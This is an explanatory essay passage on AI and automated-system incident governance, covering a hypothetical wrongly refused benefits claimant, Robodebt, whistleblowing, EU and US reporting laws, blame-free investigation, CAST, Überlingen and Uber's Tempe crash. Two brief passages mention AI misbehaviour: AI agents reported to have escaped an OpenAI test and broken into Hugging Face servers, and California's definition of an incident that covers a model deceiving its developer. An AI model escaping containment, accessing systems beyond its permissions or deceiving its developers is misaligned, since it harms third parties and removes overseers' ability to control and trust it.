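The benefits office's seeded cases contain only errors it already knows about, and a random sample of a few hundred files may include nobody like Ana. New faults will often come to light in less orderly ways, such as through an appeal, an angry phone call or a reviewer's remark at lunch. The office can easily lose these signals, usually because someone deals with the individual case and moves on.

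| Signal | How it could reveal Ana's problem | How the office loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | She phones to say that she has not had a pay rise | The clerk records "disagrees with decision" and closes the call |
| Appeals | The appeal body reads her payslips and orders payment | The office pays her and files the ruling under her name |
| Staff concerns | A reviewer notices several people with two paydays in a month | She tells a supervisor who cannot change the model, or tells nobody |
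| Near misses | Another reviewer happens to ask for a payslip and clears a similar flag | The claimant got her money, so nobody writes it down |
| Monitoring data | False flags rise among people paid every four weeks | The monthly report gives a single figure for all claimants |

Near misses are the least harmful of these warnings, because they come before anyone loses money. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries collect them routinely, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for harms like Ana's, because a dashboard shows a failing server but not a claimant who gives up and borrows from her sister.

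Suppose that the careful office wrongly refuses 700 people a year, 60 of whom are paid every four weeks, and that one in ten of those wrongly refused appeals and wins. The office then loses 70 appeals a year, six of them because of a second payday. If four officials handle appeals, each sees one or two such cases a year and has no reason to think them unusual. But if only 2% of claimants are paid every four weeks, the office should expect one or two of them among 70 lost appeals. Six or more would happen by chance about once in 300 years. Anyone who recorded the cause of each lost appeal in a spreadsheet would see that something was wrong.

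Counting still takes a year, and one case is often enough to suggest that others were harmed. The appeal body paid Ana because two wages had landed in the same month, which could happen to anyone on the same pay cycle. If it had paid her because a payroll clerk mistyped one payslip, there would be less reason to look for others. The office could therefore add a question to the form that closes each appeal or complaint: "Could the same thing happen to someone else?" Any "yes" would go to the manager who can switch off the flags.

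### Robodebt

Australian officials had several chances to ask that question about Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid benefits that began in 2015. It used simple arithmetic and automated letters, with no machine learning. The benefits agency took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared this with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not disprove it, the agency demanded money back, sometimes for payments made years earlier.

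The average is right only for people who earn the same amount all year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lose her job and spend six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If her benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the agency would claim A$5,850 from her, although she owed nothing. People with irregular work are especially likely to need benefits, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was aimed at.

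Before the automated scheme, staff handled about 20,000 cases a year and used averaging mainly when they could not get proper wage records. At its peak, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find their old payslips.

| When | Signal | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet said no change in the law was needed |
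| Around January 2017 | Thousands of complaints and heavy press coverage | Changed the letters and the website |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that the agency could not base a debt on averaging alone | Did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found the method unlawful | Left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful | Stopped raising debts on averages alone, in November |

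When somebody produced old payslips, the agency reduced or cancelled that person's debt and carried on with everyone else's. It similarly treated each tribunal ruling as a decision about one person, although Carney had rejected the averaging method itself and the reasoning applied to every debt based on it. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have led to a published ruling that other people could use, but the agency did not appeal. Carney ruled the same way four more times in 2017, and the government did not renew Carney's appointment that September.

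The scheme stopped after two women took their cases to the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. It had continued for five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after the first tribunal ruling. By the court's later count, the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. It heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

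The consequences took even longer. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. Claimants later used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

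### Corrective culture

Officials had plenty of warnings about Robodebt, so better monitoring would probably not have stopped it. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025), in *Problems in dealing with problems*, offer a model that helps to locate the failure. Their term "corrective culture" refers to the norms and behaviour, spread across an organisation, that determine how it deals with its own problems. It has three connected elements:

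- Identification means detecting a problem.
- Interpretation means appreciating what the problem means.
- Action means responding in a way that prevents harm.

Lawyers, claimants and a tribunal member all found the fault in Robodebt, so identification worked quite well. The agency failed at interpretation when it took the complaints as evidence that people did not understand the letters. It acted on that reading by sending clearer letters about debts people did not owe.

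Hald and colleagues developed the model from existing theories of accidents and organisational learning, then examined 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020, using language-processing software and close reading. They found that when all three elements malfunction, the original problem can grow until the institution fails. To prevent this, they argue, an organisation needs "double-loop learning", in which it corrects both the error and the way it handles errors. They think this requires feedback too strong and clear to explain away. A Federal Court case was much harder to explain away than an unpublished ruling about one person's debt.

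Governments hold public inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong, so the study has no comparison group of organisations that had the same bad habits but avoided serious failure. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how failures develop than of how often a poor corrective culture leads to one.

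The benefits office can still use the model to examine itself. For each of its last ten problems, it could record when somebody first noticed it, when somebody with authority recognised it as a fault in the system, and when something changed. If the ruling on Ana's appeal arrived on 3 March, the responsible manager read it on 20 May and the flags stopped on 21 May, the office acts quickly but is very slow to interpret what it receives. A weekly meeting to read the appeals it has lost might shorten that delay, but a new dashboard would not help much.

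Regulators have begun to ask for something similar. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls on companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It also calls on them to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has assigned these responsibilities, but culture is much harder to check. A list of dates like the one above would be a start.

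### People who raise concerns

Staff often notice a fault long before it appears in any statistics. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance at the Australian benefits agency, wrote to the head of the department about the errors she was seeing. The scheme ran for almost three more years. Taylor had told the right person, but that person was not obliged to act.

A useful internal channel therefore needs more than an email address. At the benefits office, a reviewer should be able to report a concern without going through her supervisor, who may have chosen the model. The person who receives the concern should acknowledge it within a few days and answer it with reasons by a fixed date. If no answer comes, the concern should go automatically to someone the managers don't control, such as the clerk of the appeal body. The office should offer anonymity but explain its limits, because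 in a team of three reviewers everybody will know who wrote the note about four-weekly wages. The office can also test the channel by having someone submit a realistic concern and timing how long it takes to reach a person who can switch off the flags.

Many of the largest AI companies say little in public about such channels. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks and policies of 11 developers and found a clear commitment to internal escalation or whistleblowing in only four. One of the four was OpenAI, which soon became an example of how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a channel is safe.

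On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of its own AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

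Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not explain what information they had allegedly mishandled. Huo (2026) also reports both accounts in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* but could not establish which is right.

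Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details of an unfixed security hole, and an employee may break a real rule while doing something valuable. But the effect on everyone else depends on what they believe happened. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other researchers now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, some warnings will arrive late or not at all, even if the company was within its rights. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

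An institution can reduce this kind of doubt in advance. Before an outside evaluator arrives, it can write down what staff may share and name someone who will answer borderline questions the same day. It can also require an independent reviewer to examine any proposed dismissal of someone who has recently raised a concern or worked with an evaluator. The reviewer could see the confidential evidence and publish a short conclusion. This would not satisfy everybody, but it would be better than leaving people to choose between the company's account and the researchers'.

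The law also gives some protection to workers who report harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to let employees who work on safety report catastrophic risks anonymously, and to update them monthly on the report's progress. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employer that punishes a worker who reported a breach of certain EU laws must prove that it had other, justified grounds. This matters a lot when the employer holds all the records. However, a reviewer who reports that a model handles four-weekly wages badly may not be reporting a breach of any law, so the office's own policy would have to protect her.

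### The first response

Suppose that Ana's appeal has reached the right manager, who sees that other people must have the same problem. Nobody yet knows how many there are or whether the fault lies in the model, the wage data or the manual. The office should respond in this order:

1. **Protect the people affected.** The office pays Ana, searches for refused claimants with two paydays in one month, and restores their payments provisionally while it checks each file.
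2. **Pause or restrict the system.** It switches off the flags for everyone paid every four weeks, or for a wider group if it cannot yet say who is at risk.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** It stops automatic deletion and copies the logs, the exact version of the model and its settings, the wage data, and the manual that was in force.
4. **Tell those harmed.** It writes to everyone it has found, including people who never complained.
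5. **Notify the vendor and the authorities.** It says what it knows so far.

The first three steps can all happen within an hour if different people are responsible for them. The office should name someone on each shift who may take these steps without calling a meeting, because otherwise a fault that appears on a Friday evening can run until Monday.

The third step can conflict with people's wish to fix the problem. If the vendor installs a corrected model that night and overwrites the old one, nobody may ever find out exactly why the old one flagged Ana. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system who is investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor can usually avoid the conflict by keeping a working copy of the old version.

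Technical logs alone will not explain what happened. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping organisational records, such as changes made since launch, the safeguards people believed they had, and who approved what. In Ana's case, these would show that the managers thought the reviewers were an independent check, while the manual sent the reviewers to the same wage record. Investigators need these records to work out how a harm arose when everyone followed the rules. However, detailed logs contain private information, and attackers can sometimes identify people even after names are removed. The office should therefore restrict access to the incident copy and set a date for deleting it.

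A letter to people the office has harmed should state what went wrong, what the office does not know yet, when the money will arrive and whom to call. It should also say that they do not need to appeal, but that the office will accept late appeals. The office should send the letter even if the cause is not yet clear and lawyers advise waiting in case it creates liability. A claimant who is short of rent needs to know now that her money is coming, and the letter can describe an error without assigning blame.

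### Pausing before the cause is known

The main argument for pausing early is that the harm continues while people investigate. In the careful office, the model and reviewers each year wrongly refuse 700 people and stop 1,350 improper claims. Suppose the investigation takes six weeks and the flags for people paid every four weeks stop about 20 improper claims a year.

| During six weeks | People spared a wrongful refusal | Improper claims paid |
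|---|---|---|
| Pause nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pause flags for people paid every four weeks | 7 | 2 |
| Pause all flags | 81 | 156 |

The narrow pause is clearly worthwhile. Whether to pause everything depends on how likely the fault is to extend beyond one pay cycle, and on how the office weighs a wrongful refusal against an improper payment. If the office cannot yet define the group at risk, it could start by pausing all cases with irregular wages and narrow the pause as it learns more.

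Pausing a system too quickly can do harm, because some systems protect people. A hospital that disables a faulty sepsis alarm will have fewer false alarms but may miss patients whom the alarm would have caught. The fallback may also be worse than the faulty system, especially if staff are out of practice at working without it. And if every concern leads to a pause, staff may become reluctant to raise concerns because they know how much trouble a pause will cause their colleagues.

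These arguments are much weaker when the decision can wait. Australia was often pursuing debts that were years old, so a three-month pause in 2017 would have done the government little harm beyond delaying some collections. People who live on their payments need them more urgently than the office needs to stop them. In both situations the institution should pause the collections or stoppages first and investigate afterwards. In the hospital, it makes more sense to keep the alarm running and add a nurse's check until somebody finds the cause.

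The benefits office should also decide beforehand what happens to money it pays out during a pause. If it later demands repayment from people who reported their income honestly, it could do the same kind of damage as Robodebt. Writing off those overpayments would be simpler, unless there is evidence of fraud. The office also needs to say who can end the pause and on what evidence. That person should not be the manager who falls behind on targets while the flags are off.

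### Duties to report

The three laws in this table require reports of rather different AI incidents, and most harms to ordinary people fall outside at least two of them.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Near misses; minor harms, even if many people suffer them |
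| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Harm from ordinary systems; most near misses |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of frontier models | Same definition as California | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California |

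Sidhu and colleagues point out that the deception clause in California's SB 53 covers an event before it has hurt anyone, whereas the EU definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. New York's legislature originally planned to define incidents by thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but then adopted California's definition. Neither American law would apply to Ana's refusal or Robodebt.

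Article 73 might apply to a European scheme like Robodebt. A suicide could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes harm that a system leads to indirectly, and so could a breach of data protection or equality law. The two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" probably would not apply, because the definition reproduced in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) concerns harm that crosses borders. A national benefits scheme could wrong 433,000 people without meeting that definition. According to the same draft, the Act creates no duty to report an "incident" that is not serious.

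Sidhu and colleagues also point out that when one fault in a model harms many people, it is unclear whether to count one incident or many. If 60 people each go eight weeks without money, that might together be a serious incident, or 60 small ones that nobody has to report. Some researchers want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, partly because minor harms can become severe in total. The objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could read. A reasonable compromise would be to let institutions report minor cases as quarterly totals, grouped by cause, which would have made the pattern in Ana's case visible with very little paperwork.

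Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the amendment passed in July did not change that date. The amendment, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as covering duties under Chapter III.

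But Article 73 probably binds very few providers yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The benefits office's vendor could argue that it does not have to report anything under Article 73 until those rules apply to its model, in December 2027 at the earliest.

The guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Sidhu and colleagues still described the reporting templates as drafts in the summer of 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the draft guidance transfers the duty to report to the deployer if the provider doesn't reply to it within 24 hours. The benefits office should therefore find out in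 advance which authority to contact.

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under the EU Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines in the accompanying voluntary code, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that follow the code must update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code goes further than Article 73 by requiring the final report to include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

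OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Since the Commission had to ask for the number, it probably did not have a complete count from the reports.

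The maximum reporting periods in Article 73 start on the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. An office that files every lost appeal under the claimant's name may never become aware of one, so the period may never start. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and requires the investigation to follow, so there is no need to spend all 15 days finding the cause before reporting. The Commission has said, about the duty for general-purpose models, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Comparing this with data breach reports, act legal doubts that it will always hold in practice.

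Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a first report mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. For Ana's case, the office could write one on the first afternoon:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System | Benefits model, the version in use since January | Known |
| Harm | Claimants wrongly refused payment, one of them for eight weeks | Known |
| People affected | About 60 a year | Estimated |
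| Suspected cause | Two four-weekly wages in one calendar month look like a rise in income | Estimated |
| Other pay patterns affected | | Unknown |
| Action so far | Payments restored provisionally; flags off for people paid every four weeks; old version saved | Known |

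## Investigating when everyone followed the rules

The benefits office could write its first report on Ana's case in an afternoon, but it could only estimate the cause. A disciplinary inquiry would add nothing about the cause, because it would end once it was clear that the reviewer had followed the manual. Safety investigators have to find out why following the manual gave the wrong answer.

Organisations tend to be bad at investigating harm that occurred when everyone followed the rules. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports that regulators have doubts about how well companies learn and want analyses that uncover underlying causes. The British safety charity RoSPA observes that after an accident people often want an easy explanation so they can clean up and move on.

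### Setting up the investigation

An internal team can start the same day and already knows the manual. But its members may report to the manager who chose the model, and it is easier to criticise a reviewer than the boss. The office could let its own staff look into small, contained faults and bring in outsiders when the harm is serious or the managers' decisions are in question. Ana's case would call for outsiders because the managers approved the manual.

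Outside investigators usually handle aviation accidents. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, the German air accident bureau (BFU) led the investigation, not the Swiss company that had been controlling both aircraft. Switzerland, Russia, Bahrain and the United States took part through their own representatives.

The office also has to decide what to publish. Witnesses speak more freely in private, but if the report is secret, people outside the investigation can't learn from it and managers can hide embarrassing findings. Aviation investigators restrict access to interviews and cockpit recordings but publish their findings. The office could do the same by leaving out names, protecting the interview notes and publishing everything else. It should give Ana a copy before the press gets one.

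The hardest choice is whether to combine the investigation with discipline and litigation. The BFU's report on Überlingen, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), cites a German law under which an investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Switzerland's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau put a similar notice on its report about a near collision at Zurich in 2001. American law bars people who sue for damages from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence.

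Investigators want this separation because a reviewer who expects to lose her job will give the shortest answers she can. RoSPA notes that near misses are usually easier to learn from than injuries because people are less afraid of prosecution and claims. But separation may mean that witnesses have to tell their story twice and that the people who discover wrongdoing have no power to act on it.

The benefits office could run two inquiries that share the logs, the manual and the emails but not the safety interviews. It would also have to tell witnesses about any exception to this before they speak, for example that investigators would pass on a finding that someone forged a payslip.

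### Just culture, and whom it protects

A safety investigation can leave blame aside entirely, but the employer still has to decide what to do about a reviewer who made a mistake. Under a just culture, staff can report honest errors without punishment, while the employer still sanctions reckless conduct. Blame-free investigations and a just culture often go together in aviation, but an organisation can have one without the other.

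Ana's own reviewer is an easy case, because she did as the manual required. The reviewer in the earlier variation, who ticked the box for payslips without asking for any, is harder. A common test is whether a colleague with the same training and workload would have done the same. The office could give ten other reviewers similar files under the same deadline. If nine ask for the payslips, the office has reason to hold the original reviewer responsible. If eight also tick the box without asking, punishing one reviewer won't change much, and the investigator should look at the deadline.

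This test only shows whether conduct was normal. Normal conduct can still be unacceptable, because a whole office can drift into a bad habit. When that happens, someone in charge either knew about it or should have been checking, so the investigation has to include management too.

Staff also have to believe a policy. Eight months before the Überlingen collision, Skyguide, the Swiss company involved, had published a safety policy that raised the possibility of a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme. The BFU found that some controllers suspected the existing internal scheme might be used to punish them, so it did not work as a confidential way of finding errors.

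Critics object that no-blame investigations protect the powerful. Managers write the policy and decide which errors count as honest, and a finding that "the system failed" can spare the executive who designed the system from blame. Bereaved families may take "no blame" to mean that no one will be held accountable.

One reply is that a blame-free investigation does not stop police and prosecutors from opening a case, gathering their own evidence and charging a director. Another is that directors are rarely blamed without a safety investigation either, because suspicion tends to fall on the person who touched the controls last, who is usually junior and easy to identify.

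Both replies are good, but they depend on who runs the investigation. If an employer investigates itself, keeps the report secret and calls this a just culture, the critics are right. The principle also does not protect people who conceal a known fault. Anyone at the Post Office or Fujitsu who knew that Horizon could produce false data and let prosecutions go ahead was not making the kind of honest error that the principle covers.

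### Knowing how the story ends

Investigators know what happened next, which nobody knew on the day. That knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

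Outcome bias is the related habit of judging a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse when the patient died than when he lived, even though the doctor had the same information in both versions.

In an office, outcome bias also affects which decisions anyone examines. If a reviewer skips the payslip check in 50 files, and 48 of those claimants were not entitled to the money, an investigator who starts from harm will find only two of the 50 careless decisions. The investigator should therefore sample files in which the same reviewer took the same shortcut and nothing went wrong.

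It also helps to reconstruct events from each person's point of view. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, began by constructing a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. In Ana's case, the reviewer's timeline would contain a flag, a wage record with two payments and an instruction in the manual to compare them. It would not contain "four-weekly pay", because nothing about it appeared on her screen. Phrases such as "she failed to notice" are a sign that the writer is relying on hindsight again. They describe something that did not happen and leave out what she was looking at instead.

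### CAST, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) from the idea that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe. This can happen even when every part works as designed. The method has five steps, shown here with Ana's case.

1. **Define the loss and the limit that should have prevented it.** The loss is that an entitled claimant went without money. The limit might be: "The office must not refuse a claim until evidence independent of the model supports the refusal."
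2. **Draw who controls what.** Managers control reviewers through the manual, and reviewers control payments through their decisions. The drawing also shows the information that should come back up, such as appeal rulings.
3. **Examine each party in turn.** Ask what it was meant to prevent, what it did, what it knew, and why its action made sense at the time. The managers were meant to prevent wrongful refusals. They thought that the reviewers were an independent check, and no report had ever told them otherwise.
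4. **Look across the whole drawing.** Some faults belong to nobody in particular. The appeal body knew that two paydays could fall in one month, but its rulings went into individual claimants' files and never reached the people who wrote the manual.
5. **Recommend changes to the controls.** Each recommendation should restore a limit or a missing piece of information. It also needs an owner, since somebody has to check later whether the change worked.

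Root-cause analysis, the more familiar approach, usually works backwards along a chain of causes. In the popular version, the investigator keeps asking "why?", often five times. Ana lost her money because a reviewer refused her claim. The reviewer refused it because the record showed two wages, which happened because her employer pays every four weeks. The model flagged the second wage because it counts by calendar month. So the root cause is counting by calendar month, which the vendor can fix in a week.

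The office should make that fix, but the next fault in the wage data would still get past both checks. Another investigator could have started by asking why the reviewer did not see a payslip and concluded that the manual was the root cause. The root cause an investigator finds depends on which "why" they ask first and on when people get tired of asking.

This is a little unfair to careful practitioners of root-cause analysis, who follow several branches and include management. CAST takes longer, the analyst still chooses where the system ends, and it can produce forty contributing factors without showing which ones matter most. Finding more factors also doesn't prove that CAST prevents more accidents. For a mistyped payslip, five whys are probably enough. CAST is worth the trouble when harm got past every one of several safeguards.

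### Überlingen: two safeguards that cancelled out

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo jet flown by two pilots, killing everyone on board both aircraft. They had been approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet, and Skyguide's air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft independently of controllers on the ground. If a collision is close, the devices on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The BFU reconstructed the last minute as follows:

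| Seconds before collision | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Has not yet warned either crew | Hear a TCAS traffic warning | Hear a TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend | Prepare to descend | |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | Start down as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Acknowledge it and continue down | Continue down |
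| 13 | Is dealing with another aircraft | Continue down | Report a "TCAS descent", which he does not hear |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb | Continue down |

In CAST's terms, the system had to keep the aircraft apart and prevent one safeguard from undoing another. Each party's role in that looks different from its own point of view.

The air traffic controller was supposed to have spotted the conflict minutes earlier. He was alone at the radar because his colleague had gone to rest, and he was moving between two workstations with screens set to different scales. Technicians changing the system that night had put the radar into a reduced mode and switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

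A delayed Airbus then needed to land at Friedrichshafen, and the backup telephone did not work when the controller tried to call the airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw an alarm about the two aircraft and called Zurich eleven times without getting through.

The reduced radar mode had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him this. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. He could not see the TCAS instructions because the automatic link that would have sent them to the ground was not in use.

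His conduct fell short in some respects. Neither he nor his colleague had read the notices about the night's work, although their schedule gave them time to. The BFU considered this omission relatively unimportant, since the notices did not explain which equipment they would lose. He did not ask his assistant to handle the calls to Friedrichshafen. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

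The Tupolev crew had already begun to obey the controller's order to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order and told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which made it seem sensible to descend below it.

According to their manual, the most important protection against collisions was to follow controllers' instructions correctly and watch the surrounding airspace, and TCAS was an additional instrument. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order, so the pilots did break a rule by descending. They had passed a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, because their airline had none equipped for it.

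**The Boeing crew** did what their training required. The copilot had just left his seat for the lavatory when the first warning sounded, and he hurried back. The crew reported their descent as soon as the radio channel was free, but a call from the Airbus overlapped with theirs. The BFU found that they had reacted correctly. They followed the right instruction, but that could not save them because the other crew was following a different one.

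The designers of TCAS had partly provided for this kind of problem. The device could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction, a condition meant to stop it from changing its orders too often. The two aircraft descended at almost the same height, so it never reversed its orders.

The collision happened only because both safeguards, the controller and TCAS, intervened. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented it if TCAS had not intervened. If the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS instead, the two aircraft would have moved apart. Investigators who tested each safeguard separately could have found no fault in either.

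### Above the control room

Skyguide's managers were meant to keep enough controllers at the radar. The night shift once had three, so that two could work while the third rested. When staff were short, the company cut the shift to two but let the long rest breaks continue, which left one controller working alone while the other rested. This was never an official procedure, but managers knew about it and tolerated it for years.

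This is understandable because there was little traffic at night, the breaks made the shifts more comfortable, and an independent audit in December 2000 had found no critical safety problems. But there had been a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, again working alone, let two aircraft get too close. The company held a 30-minute debriefing, kept no record of it, and added a distance scale to the radar screens.

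On the night of the collision, the company also failed to use a manager who could help with the systems and a technical expert. Both were in the building to support the work, but nobody had explained their roles to the controller. Nobody had told the company's risk manager about the planned changes, so the risk manager could not assess them.

Skyguide received the widest criticism of all those involved, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

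The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the rules that countries copy into their own. One of its documents said that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, but this was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. Its document on flight procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer of TCAS described it as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that TCAS could only work if every crew obeyed it at once.

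On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. Its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the crew to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other crew followed their own TCAS and also descended. The pilots avoided a collision by sight at the last moment, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, less than two weeks after the Überlingen collision, and asked ICAO to clarify the rules.

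In November 2003, ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A new version of the TCAS software, 7.1, can reverse its orders when two aircraft descend together as these did, but European rules did not require it on existing airliners until December 2015.

Meanwhile, the search for a culprit continued. In February 2004, three months before the BFU published its report, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide, giving three suspended prison sentences and fining the fourth. It acquitted four other employees. Japan's courts instead convicted the trainee and the supervisor sitting beside the trainee.

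The Swiss convictions are fairly good evidence against the charge that blame-free investigation protects managers. The BFU could describe the night shift without deciding who was guilty, and the court could then decide guilt under its own rules. The convictions are weaker evidence that prosecution makes flying safer. ICAO had changed its rule almost four years before the verdict, and the Swiss court had no power to rewrite the software.

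### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at a mobile phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

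In this case, the operator broke Uber's rule against using phones. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and then asked why so much had depended on one person's attention.

The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 110 metres away. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the self-driving system was on.

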